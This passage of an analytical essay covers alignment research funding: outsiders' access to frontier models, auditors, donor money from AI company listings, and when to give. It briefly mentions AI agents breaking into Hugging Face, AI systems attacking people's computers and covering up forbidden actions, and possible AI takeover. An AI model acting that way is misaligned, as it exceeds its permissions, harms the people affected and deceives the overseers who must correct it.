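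API access multiplies outsiders' labour too. At the $22 per agent-hour in Anthropic's April study, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours, or what 23 people work in a year. That would pay for about 55 projects the size of the one that beat the human researchers' methods in that study. A small non-profit could never have hired that much help before. Outside alignment research can therefore grow a great deal on problems with a reliable score, even while companies own nearly all the chips.

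The companies' own labour also grows, and they have better models and far more compute to run them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference in compute at around 10,000-fold. He was speaking loosely on social media, but even a 100-fold gap would be large. Outsiders could do much more research than today and still fall further behind the companies whose claims they want to check.

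The lag of open-weight models may also matter more than it used to. If frontier models improve twice as fast and open-weight models stay six months behind, the gap in capability doubles. Results from open models may not carry over to frontier models either. The method from the April study, for example, made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

Limited access holds back research on the newest models much more than other research. More money or chips would let outsiders study many well-defined problems on open models, but would not help much if they needed the weights of a closed model.

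### Outside evaluators and audits

Some evaluators now have much closer access to the newest models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, although Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

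New rules will make outside checks more common. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

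An auditor could examine things that no outsider can see now, such as whether a company follows its own safety policy or how it calculated safety's share of compute. But an audit doesn't by itself give other researchers the weights, training data or chips they might need to study why a frontier model deceives its users. The public might also see only the auditor's conclusions, as happened with much of METR's assessment. A company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one unless the rules set standards for independence and skill.

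Evaluation also has different aims from alignment research. METR's staff are inside Anthropic to assess risks, which leaves them little time to develop new ways of aligning models. A company could open up alignment research by letting outside researchers run approved experiments on its models under supervision, without giving them the weights. The company would have to provide staff time and compute, which no audit requirement obliges it to do.

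### Whether fewer teams means fewer ideas

If a few companies control access to the newest models, their priorities could determine which problems anyone studies. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term attempt to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that it now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is developing ways to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't express in words, and investigating why models have behaved badly.

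The team did this because a complete explanation has proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have made progress. The company also needs to understand serious incidents, including cases in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

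Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems on which it could measure its progress. Two leading teams have therefore shifted in the same direction. If five teams each pursue a different approach with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If all five pursue the same approach, their combined effort would have to raise its chance of success from 20% to 67% to do as well.

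This doesn't show that concentration caused the change. Independent researchers who saw the same disappointing results, and expected very capable AI within a few years, might have made the same choice. But some of the pressure comes from working inside a company. Anthropic, unlike a university group, has to investigate its own models' misbehaviour.

Long-term work continues elsewhere, including at Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can understand a model through its individual neurons, which many had thought too complicated to study directly. Even this work may not stay independent, because OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's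 chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who co-wrote the paper and used to work at OpenAI. A deal could give Goodfire's researchers better models to study, but it would leave one fewer group choosing its own research questions.

### The benefits of concentration

Researchers inside frontier companies see new failures first. They can examine a model before its release, trace a problem back through its training and try a correction in the next version. Someone outside may notice the same problem months later, and then has to persuade the company to act on it. If dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, a small team with full access could achieve more than a much larger one that can study only weaker models.

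A small number of developers can also coordinate more easily. In Gan's model of racing companies, catastrophe was less likely when fewer of them were racing. This is a reason to have only a few companies build frontier models, but not a reason to have those companies do all the alignment research. A few developers could give many outside researchers supervised access to their models.

Secrecy also has benefits. Research on how to defeat a model's safeguards can help criminals as well as the people trying to strengthen them, and details of how AI speeds up research could help a less careful developer catch up. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could be useful to malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. These are much better reasons to withhold methods than to withhold aggregate figures, such as the share of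 research compute spent on safety. Anthropic published that share for one week in July, and a competitor could do very little with the number.

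## Money for alignment research from donors and governments

Alignment researchers outside the frontier companies need salaries and computing time as well as access to models. A small group of donors pays for most of their work, and governments have begun to contribute. The fortunes that AI companies are creating could soon far exceed the funding from both, but donors have promised very little of that money to alignment research.

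### What donors and governments spend now

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, according to Julian Hazell, who works there. These grants fund alignment research as well as other work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities.

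Other donors give less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million of grants in its 2025 round. Most of this went to AI, including policy work and campaigning. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had six people working on AI grants in late 2025. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation through Coefficient Giving. If their foundation also provided more than half of the philanthropic money for technical work, all donors spent less than about $280 million on it in 2025.

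If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including overheads and some computing, $140 million pays for about 560 people and $280 million for about 1,100. The real numbers are probably lower, because part of the money goes to training courses, conferences and larger experiments.

Governments mostly pay for their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has reported funding of about £66 million a year, which covers misuse research and tests of new models as well as alignment. It also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. The project began with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. Government grants specifically for outside alignment research therefore appear to total tens of millions of dollars, well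 below what donors give.

### The money expected from AI wealth

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so this would be an increase of 6% to 7%. Berger's figure is a model projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI both going public. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated the addition at $37 billion or more a year, which Pollard describes as "napkin math".

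Anthropic has listed, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). OpenAI is still private. It announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, but it has warned that a listing "may be a while" (quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. At $87.64, the closing price on 23 November, the stake was worth about $74 billion. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% from a set baseline, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share. Shareholders had to approve the commitment, and *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reported in October that they would vote after the listing. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing shows the shares as already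 contributed. The company has not announced a timetable for giving the money away.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their personal equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. This is the largest sum but the least certain, because Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

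About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match would add $53 billion, at $95 a share.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) values the stake at about $130 billion at the time of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. At the $850 billion valuation investors put on OpenAI in 2026, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. During the restructuring, the foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for technical work that helps society withstand the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money between the two.

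| Money | Size | Status | Set aside for alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants | Over $140 million in 2025 | Already granted | Part |
| New American giving from AI wealth | About $40 billion a year | Projected, if both companies list | None |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Committed, with no timetable for payments | None |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Pledged, with most shares not yet free to sell | None |
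| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $118 billion | Pledged, but not legally binding | None |
| OpenAI Foundation's commitment | $25 billion | Pledged, with no deadline | An unspecified part of "AI resilience" |

The table values Anthropic's shares at $87.64. Adding its rows together would count some money twice, because much of the projected $40 billion a year would come from the funds and pledges listed below it.

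The projection also depends on donors giving quickly. The three Anthropic sums and the OpenAI Foundation's whole stake total $390 billion to $480 billion. Spending $40 billion a year would use 8% to 10% of that, much more than the 5% or so that US law requires private foundations to pay out each year. Donors could give more slowly if share prices rose or a lot of money came from people at other companies.

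### How much might go to alignment

If alignment research received 2% of $40 billion a year, it would have $800 million, almost six times Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025. A 0.5% share would be $200 million, and a 5% share would be $2 billion. Nobody has promised any of these shares. Even $800 million a year would be less than the value of the computing power that Anthropic alone gives to safety research, which is roughly $350 million in three months, or $1.4 billion a year at that rate.

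Anthropic's plans suggest that little of the Public Benefit Fund will go to alignment research. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It wants the fund to support other kinds of giving, such as large donations to traditional charities or direct payments to particular groups. It gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem the fund could address.

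Anthropic's smaller commitments are not for outside alignment research either. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic has also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Individual donors may choose differently. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good and has long treated AI safety as a priority. Some people in the movement worry that these donors will favour technical research so heavily that campaigns for regulation, or for a pause in AI development, will struggle to raise money.

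But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds health and anti-poverty programmes, to $1 billion, about seven times what it granted for technical AI safety in all of 2025. And not every founder will give according to the movement's priorities. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said at least one will soon donate to a government savings programme for children.

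### Why the money will arrive slowly

Most of Anthropic's shareholders cannot sell yet because they agreed to a lock-up, a period after the listing when insiders must keep their shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that non-founder directors, officers and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. It also reports that another 1.3 billion of the about 15.5 billion shares covered by the agreements become free to sell between mid-December and early February. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders may have to wait until November 2027, though some of their shares could become available around May.

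Money can then sit in an account for years. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which let people donate shares now, usually with an immediate tax deduction, and choose the charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, and neither does Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, because it is a limited liability company rather than a charitable foundation.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks AI donors will feel more urgency than earlier technology billionaires, few of whom have given away most of their fortunes. Adam Nash also expects AI donors to give quickly, though he runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff.

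Donors also need people who can judge research proposals. Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators, or one for every $47 million it gave that year. At that rate, $800 million would require about 17 investigators. That is few people, but Coefficient Giving has had trouble hiring senior staff. It acknowledged in its review of 2024 that it had increased its spending on technical safety too slowly. Tyler John, a former employee, recalls good proposals waiting too long or being turned down because nobody had time to assess them properly.

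### Whether the field could use the money well

Coefficient Giving's recent growth is evidence that the field can use more money. Its technical safety team tripled over about a year and its grants grew 3.5-fold, while Hazell judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. This suggests that a shortage of grant-makers, not of good projects, was limiting spending. But the team was assessing its own grants, often before the research had produced results, and going from $140 million to $800 million would be a much larger step.

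At $250,000 a person, $800 million would employ 3,200 people, and $140 million would employ 560. Increasing the number of capable researchers from 560 to 3,200 would take more than six years at 30% growth a year and more than four years at 50%. New researchers also need supervision. If one senior researcher can guide five others, a workforce of 3,200 needs more than 500 senior researchers, nearly as many people as $140 million would employ in total.

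Other charities have bottlenecks that money can remove more easily. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, found that many recipients lacked the mobile phones they needed to receive it. It raised investment this year for a supply chain that can deliver more phones, at about $15 each. Alignment organisations cannot increase the supply of experienced researchers as easily, and they compete for them with frontier companies that pay far more.

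Funders can spend money on computing power much faster than on hiring. At $3 per chip-hour, $400 million would rent about 15,000 H100 chips for a year, almost three times as many chips as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has. At $22 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's April study, another $400 million would buy 18 million hours of work from automated researchers. Their work would suit problems where results can be scored reliably, provided enough people could design the tests and check the results.

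A sudden increase could also lower standards. If donors felt they had to spend $800 million in the first year, they might fund weak projects or bid up the salaries of the same few researchers.

### Money that evaluators cannot take

Evaluators need money that does not come from the companies they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of the company's research speed. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit, to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Stan reports that Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If OpenAI had been paying for Redwood's other work, outsiders could reasonably have wondered whether Redwood had softened its conclusions.

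Most of the new money would not be independent of AI companies. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, so Anthropic will decide who receives its grants. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told AFP that "transparency is voluntary" under this arrangement. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, so it is not independent of the company either (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). An employee's personal donation gives the company less control, but the donor may still own shares that would lose value after a critical report.

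An evaluator could take money from Anthropic's staff and assess only OpenAI, but it would then depend on the wealth of OpenAI's main competitor. Almost any AI money would create a conflict of interest for an organisation that assesses every frontier company. Even Coefficient Giving has had a connection to the industry, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit last year to avoid profiting from it personally.

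Donors can reduce the problem by giving up control. They could sell their shares and give an evaluator several years' budget at once, so it would not have to please them to get next year's money. They could also pay into a common fund whose managers choose the projects. The UK's Alignment Project works somewhat like this: OpenAI contributes money, but the government's institute runs the fund. Neither approach completely removes a company's influence, because evaluators may still hope for another gift.

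A funder's independence from AI companies matters less when other people can check the research results. If a grant from Anthropic's employees pays for a training method that makes models more honest, researchers elsewhere can test the method. Donors connected to AI companies could fund this kind of research, and the scarcer independent money could go to evaluators.

### Relying on one industry

The FTX Future Fund showed how quickly promised money can disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the fund in February 2022 to support AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some people had already left their jobs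 to start AI safety organisations. They had to compete with existing groups for the remaining donors' money.

Grants that had already been paid were also at risk. Effective Ventures, a charity that had received money from FTX and its fund, agreed to pay about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Anthropic's donors own shares in a publicly traded company with large revenues, so a total loss followed by demands for repayment is much less likely. But their donations could still shrink quickly. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. US share indexes hit seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Two trading days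 later, Anthropic's shares were 10% below their first close.

TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Canelakes repeated the calculation at $87.64 and got about $144 billion. The $12 billion difference would pay for 15 years of alignment research at $800 million a year. The loss was on paper and the remaining sum is still enormous, but a research group cannot plan its staffing around a total that changes this much in a few days. If a group got 80% of its budget from AI donors and they halved their giving, it would lose 40% of its income. Frontier companies might cut their own safety budgets at the same time, because they also depend on investors' confidence in AI.

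Donors may still have a reason to keep the money they plan to give in AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, alignment research becomes more urgent, and the shares may rise and provide more money for it. If AI disappoints, donors have less to give, but the research is also less urgent.

This protection is unreliable because share prices also respond to interest rates, financing costs and competition. In November 2026, they fell even as METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A donor could protect researchers from a crash by selling AI shares once the lock-up ends and keeping enough in cash or government bonds to cover the grants already promised, but would give up some of the gains if AI shares rose.

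## Giving and working now or later

Anthropic's staff and founders cannot move most of their wealth before spring 2027, and they have promised very little of it to alignment research. Donors who already have money can spend it before that wealth becomes available, or keep it until AI systems can do more of the research for less. People planning their careers face a similar choice about when to work on alignment.

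### Why timing changes the value of work and money

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared an hour of work done early with an hour done late. One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger came from something else, or that other AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

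Other effects favour an early start. If a field is working on the wrong things, correcting its course does more good the sooner it happens. Better training or organisation helps in every later year. Early work can also create more labour later, and Ord thought an hour spent bringing people into the field could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work. Some research also has serial depth: each stage has to finish before the next can begin, so extra people at the end can't make up for lost time. Ord was least sure about this effect, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

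Ord concluded that people should first set the field's course and help it grow, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. Research on specific dangers might be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as other work. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or gives the field enough credibility to attract more researchers.

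When Ord wrote this in 2014, the median expert in one survey expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so "later" meant decades away. Many forecasts now put it much sooner. By Ord's reasoning, much of the direct research that was worth postponing then no longer is.

Donors can also invest their money and give more later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a donation becomes about 11 times as large in 50 years. The economist Philip Trammell, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, is the best-known advocate of waiting. Interest rates partly reflect people's impatience, since borrowers pay to have things sooner. A donor who cares equally about people at every date can profit from this. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) report in *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* that Trammell also expects later donors to know more about what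 works, and thinks these benefits outweigh concerns such as financial risks or changes in society's values.

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) points out that the right time to give also depends on when others give. If impatient funders are paying for a cause today, a patient donor can save money for later. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) finds that patient funders in this position often invest everything they have for a long time before spending any.

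Alignment research may soon be in the opposite position, because the richest potential donors can't give yet. A patient donor who expects plenty of funding in 2028 has a reason to fill the gap in 2027, so here the same reasoning about other funders favours giving now.

A donor with a large fund also has to decide how fast to spend it. A forum post, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, gives a formula:

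**share of the fund to spend each year = (r·η − r + δ)/η**

Here r is the investment return, η measures how quickly extra spending loses value, and δ is the discount rate, which should include the yearly chance that the money stops being useful. If doubling the amount spent halves the value of the next dollar, η is 1 and the share to spend each year is δ, whatever the return. A donor with no other reason to discount the future should then spend about 2% of the fund each year if they put that chance at 2%, and about 30% if they put it at 30%.

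### A rule for waiting

A small donor can usually take the field's total funding as given. For such a donor, waiting is better if

**investment growth × chance the money can still matter × relative value of a later dollar > 1**

The relative value is how much good a later dollar does compared with a dollar today, if it arrives in time. Suppose a donor is considering investing money for two years before giving it. The money grows by 20% a year, there is a 70% chance that it can still make a difference, and new donors halve the value of an additional dollar. In another version, AI also makes each research dollar accomplish ten times as much.

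| | New donors arrive | New donors arrive and AI makes research cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over two years | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Chance the money can still matter | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relative value of a later dollar | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Result | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Better choice | Give now | Wait |

Growth and the risk of being too late almost cancel out here, because 1.44 × 0.7 is about 1. So the decision depends on how much a later dollar is worth relative to one given now.

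A return of 20% a year is also optimistic for most investments. At 5% a year, the result with new donors alone falls from 0.50 to 0.39. AI shares might do much better, but they can fall quickly, as Anthropic's did within days of its listing.

Another disadvantage of AI shares for a donor who waits is that they may rise most if AI advances very quickly, which is also when the money is most likely to come too late. Suppose they grow 2.5-fold in the 30% of cases where the donor misses the chance to help. If average growth is still 1.44, the shares must lose about 1% in the other 70% of cases. Multiplying growth in those cases by the 70% chance of being in time gives 0.69, whereas using average growth would give 1.01. Donors should therefore ask how much their investment would grow in the cases where they could still use it.

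The value of the tenfold gain from AI depends on whether later research can replace what people do today. Suppose researchers have a long list of experiments and it doesn't matter when they run them. A dollar buys one experiment now or ten later. New donors reduce the need for an extra experiment equally at both dates, so they don't weaken the case for waiting. A dollar spent later is therefore worth about ten times as much as a dollar spent now.

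Now suppose today's work achieves something later research cannot, such as training the people who will supervise that research. Later research then has its own diminishing returns. If doubling the amount of later research halves the value of the next experiment, AI that makes everyone ten times as productive also makes each experiment worth a tenth as much. A dollar then buys ten experiments that are together worth what one was worth before, so the gain from AI disappears and the result is 0.50 again.

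### What later AI could replace

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss when people can leave a problem to future AI, using drug discovery as an example. If AI will soon make finding new drugs much faster, searching by hand today helps only until that AI arrives, after which its output will far exceed that of the earlier work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are mostly concerned with problems other than alignment. People might hope to hand those problems to an aligned superintelligence, but alignment researchers can't wait for one, because someone has to solve alignment first. They can leave work only to less capable AI systems, which may make mistakes or be untrustworthy. But the reasons MacAskill and Moorhouse give for starting early apply to alignment too.

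Some things take years however clever the AI is, because institutions need time to negotiate agreements and people need time to learn. An evaluator such as METR has to build a record of sound judgements before companies will show it their secrets and the public will believe its conclusions. AI can help with the work, but it can't supply that record in advance.

Some opportunities also disappear with time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that countries may agree to share power before they know which of them will lead in AI, but the winner will have no such incentive afterwards. A guaranteed 20% of the benefits can be worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. Similarly, while it is unclear which AI company will lead, each might promise to let outside researchers study its model if it takes the lead.

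Early work can also make AI useful sooner, by collecting data, defining problems precisely and building the tools that AI researchers will need. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if progress is very fast, even a few months' head start could provide a huge amount of AI labour at a crucial time.

| Work | Could later AI do it instead? | Best time to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers and supervisors | AI can teach, but people need years of practice | Now |
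| Building evaluators and winning trust | Only partly, because trust depends on a track record | Now |
| Setting rules for audits and access | AI can help write them, but people have to agree to them in time | Now |
| Devising ways to check AI research | Only if people already have some way to check the AI's answers | Now |
| Studying how today's models misbehave | Partly, though early results show where to look | Some now |
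| Searching for training methods that improve a score | Mostly | Mostly later |

Ways to check research done by AI may become more valuable as AI labour gets cheaper. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results a month and people can check only 100. Doubling the number of agents adds no checked results, while a method that lets people check twice as fast adds 100 a month. A donor who expects much more research from AI should therefore pay early for the tests, staff and methods needed to judge it.

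The last row of the table has exceptions. Companies will keep releasing models while donors wait, so a training method discovered in 2027 could prevent harm that the same discovery in 2029 would come too late to prevent. Gan's model of a frontier company also supports early safety research when the knowledge carries over to later AI models. Delay makes most sense for experiments whose results nobody needs yet.

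### The case for giving early

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman argued that donors should give sooner because Anthropic's staff might soon have billions of dollars for similar causes. He usually donates half his income and was considering also giving some of his savings. He had learned from running a project to detect new pandemics that organisations take time to grow, so he expected many of the groups he supports to be short of money at first and later to lack the capacity to spend it.

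Kaufman imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or give half each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's budget if given this year, but only 1% if given next year. If equal percentage increases do equal good, it is worth almost nine times as much this year. Even with a 20% return and no risk of being too late, waiting a year would do only about 0.14 times as much good under the rule.

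Kaufman also gave reasons for doubt. Anthropic could fail, it might take a long time to list its shares, or its employees might prefer to fund other things. The company has since listed, seven months before the median date forecast by a prediction market when Kaufman wrote. Its value at the offer price was about five times the $300 billion in Kaufman's example. But nobody knows what the employees will choose to fund, or whether funding for alignment research will grow tenfold. If it only doubled, the same $100,000 would be worth about twice as much this year, rather than nine times as much.

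Large funders could also remove much of the advantage small donors get from giving early. If large funders expect much more money to arrive next year, they can spend more of their own now, until an extra dollar does about as much good in either year. But Coefficient Giving has few grant investigators, so small donors probably still have an advantage in funding projects that its staff haven't had time to assess.

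People who favour early giving also point out that new donors will at first choose among existing organisations, so someone who pays for a group's first year may influence where much larger sums go later. Kaufman regrets not having given more to 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, before its largest funder started supporting it. Early donors can also fund a wider range of ideas than a few big funders would. Donors with no stake in an AI company can support evaluators without a conflict of interest, which many of the new donors cannot do.

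These arguments are strongest for new organisations, training programmes and evaluators. They are much weaker for large purchases of computing time, which a group can order within a few weeks of getting the money. Early donations to charities that are short of staff may also achieve little until they can hire.

### The case for keeping a reserve

The strongest reason to wait is that AI labour may become much cheaper and better. Anthropic's automated researchers have already beaten human experts on problems where results can be scored reliably, at a small fraction of the cost. A donor who paid people to run the same experiments today could regret it within a year.

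The hardest work may still be expensive when AI first becomes able to do it. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated that the AI model GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on software tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, roughly the same as a human engineer. Some of the prices were estimates, and today's models are far more capable. Still, a donor waiting for AI that can do difficult alignment research may have to wait longer before it becomes affordable.

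A later donor should also know more. Suppose only one of three approaches to a problem will work. A donor with $3 million who can't tell which one might give $1 million to each, so only $1 million would do any good. If waiting two years would reveal the right approach, all $3 million could go to it. That threefold gain would raise the result with new donors alone from 0.50 to 1.5, so waiting would be better.

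But if every donor waited, nobody would pay for the experiments that show which approach works. The donor in this example could spend $100,000 testing each approach and keep the other $2.7 million until the results came in. Ord made an exception for this kind of early research.

A donor who rushes will also give some of today's grants to weak projects, which makes waiting look better. But with new donors alone, giving now still beats a two-year delay unless rushing wastes about half the money, assuming later grants would waste none. Weak projects can also do harm beyond their cost. Ord warned that growing a movement too quickly could change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

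Donors can give now without requiring the recipient to spend now. A training programme that receives three years of funding can offer people secure jobs, and its managers can delay hiring if they don't find good candidates. The donor can no longer move the money to a better project, so this approach suits organisations whose judgement the donor trusts.

### How shorter forecasts change the answer

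In November 2026, some forecasters sharply reduced their estimates of how much time is left. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

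Shorter forecasts affect the rule in opposite ways. They reduce the chance that money held for two years can still matter, but they also bring forward the date when AI makes research cheaper. The table shows the result of a two-year wait with 20% annual growth.

| Relative value of a later dollar | 90% chance it can still matter | 70% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
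| 1 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

If new donors halve the value of a later dollar, giving now is better under all three forecasts, while waiting is better under all three if a later dollar does five times as much good as one given now. The forecast changes the decision only when the relative value of a later dollar is between these two levels, so most donors should spend more time judging what later AI can replace than choosing between forecasts.

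The 30% column would suit someone who puts the chance of AI surpassing top experts at 50% by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028, and who thinks that money can't help after that. The 90% column is closer to Ord's view. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a 10% chance that AI would be powerful enough to transform the world within three years, with a median date of 2038. In a July interview with Wiblin, Ord kept that median but could not rule out such AI within nine months.

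The new forecasts should affect donors' plans but not determine them. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. These methods are not independent, because most draw on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data. METR's report was the biggest reason the forecasts changed. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

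Forecasts can also change between grants. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them. The largest change came in November. A donor who matched each year's giving to the latest median would have had to revise their plan twice in eight months.

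Other forecasters changed their minds too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people are overreacting. He argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show that an AI superhuman at that research would quickly surpass experts in everything else. He also thinks that more compute for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments.

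Tadepalli's objection affects whether donors should hold a reserve. A reserve is most useful if AI automates AI research soon but takes several more years to surpass experts elsewhere, because donors will then have cheap research labour and time to use it. If the second step follows the first within months, a reserve is useful only if donors can spend it almost immediately. With a six-month gap, a grant that takes four months to approve and set up leaves two months for the research.

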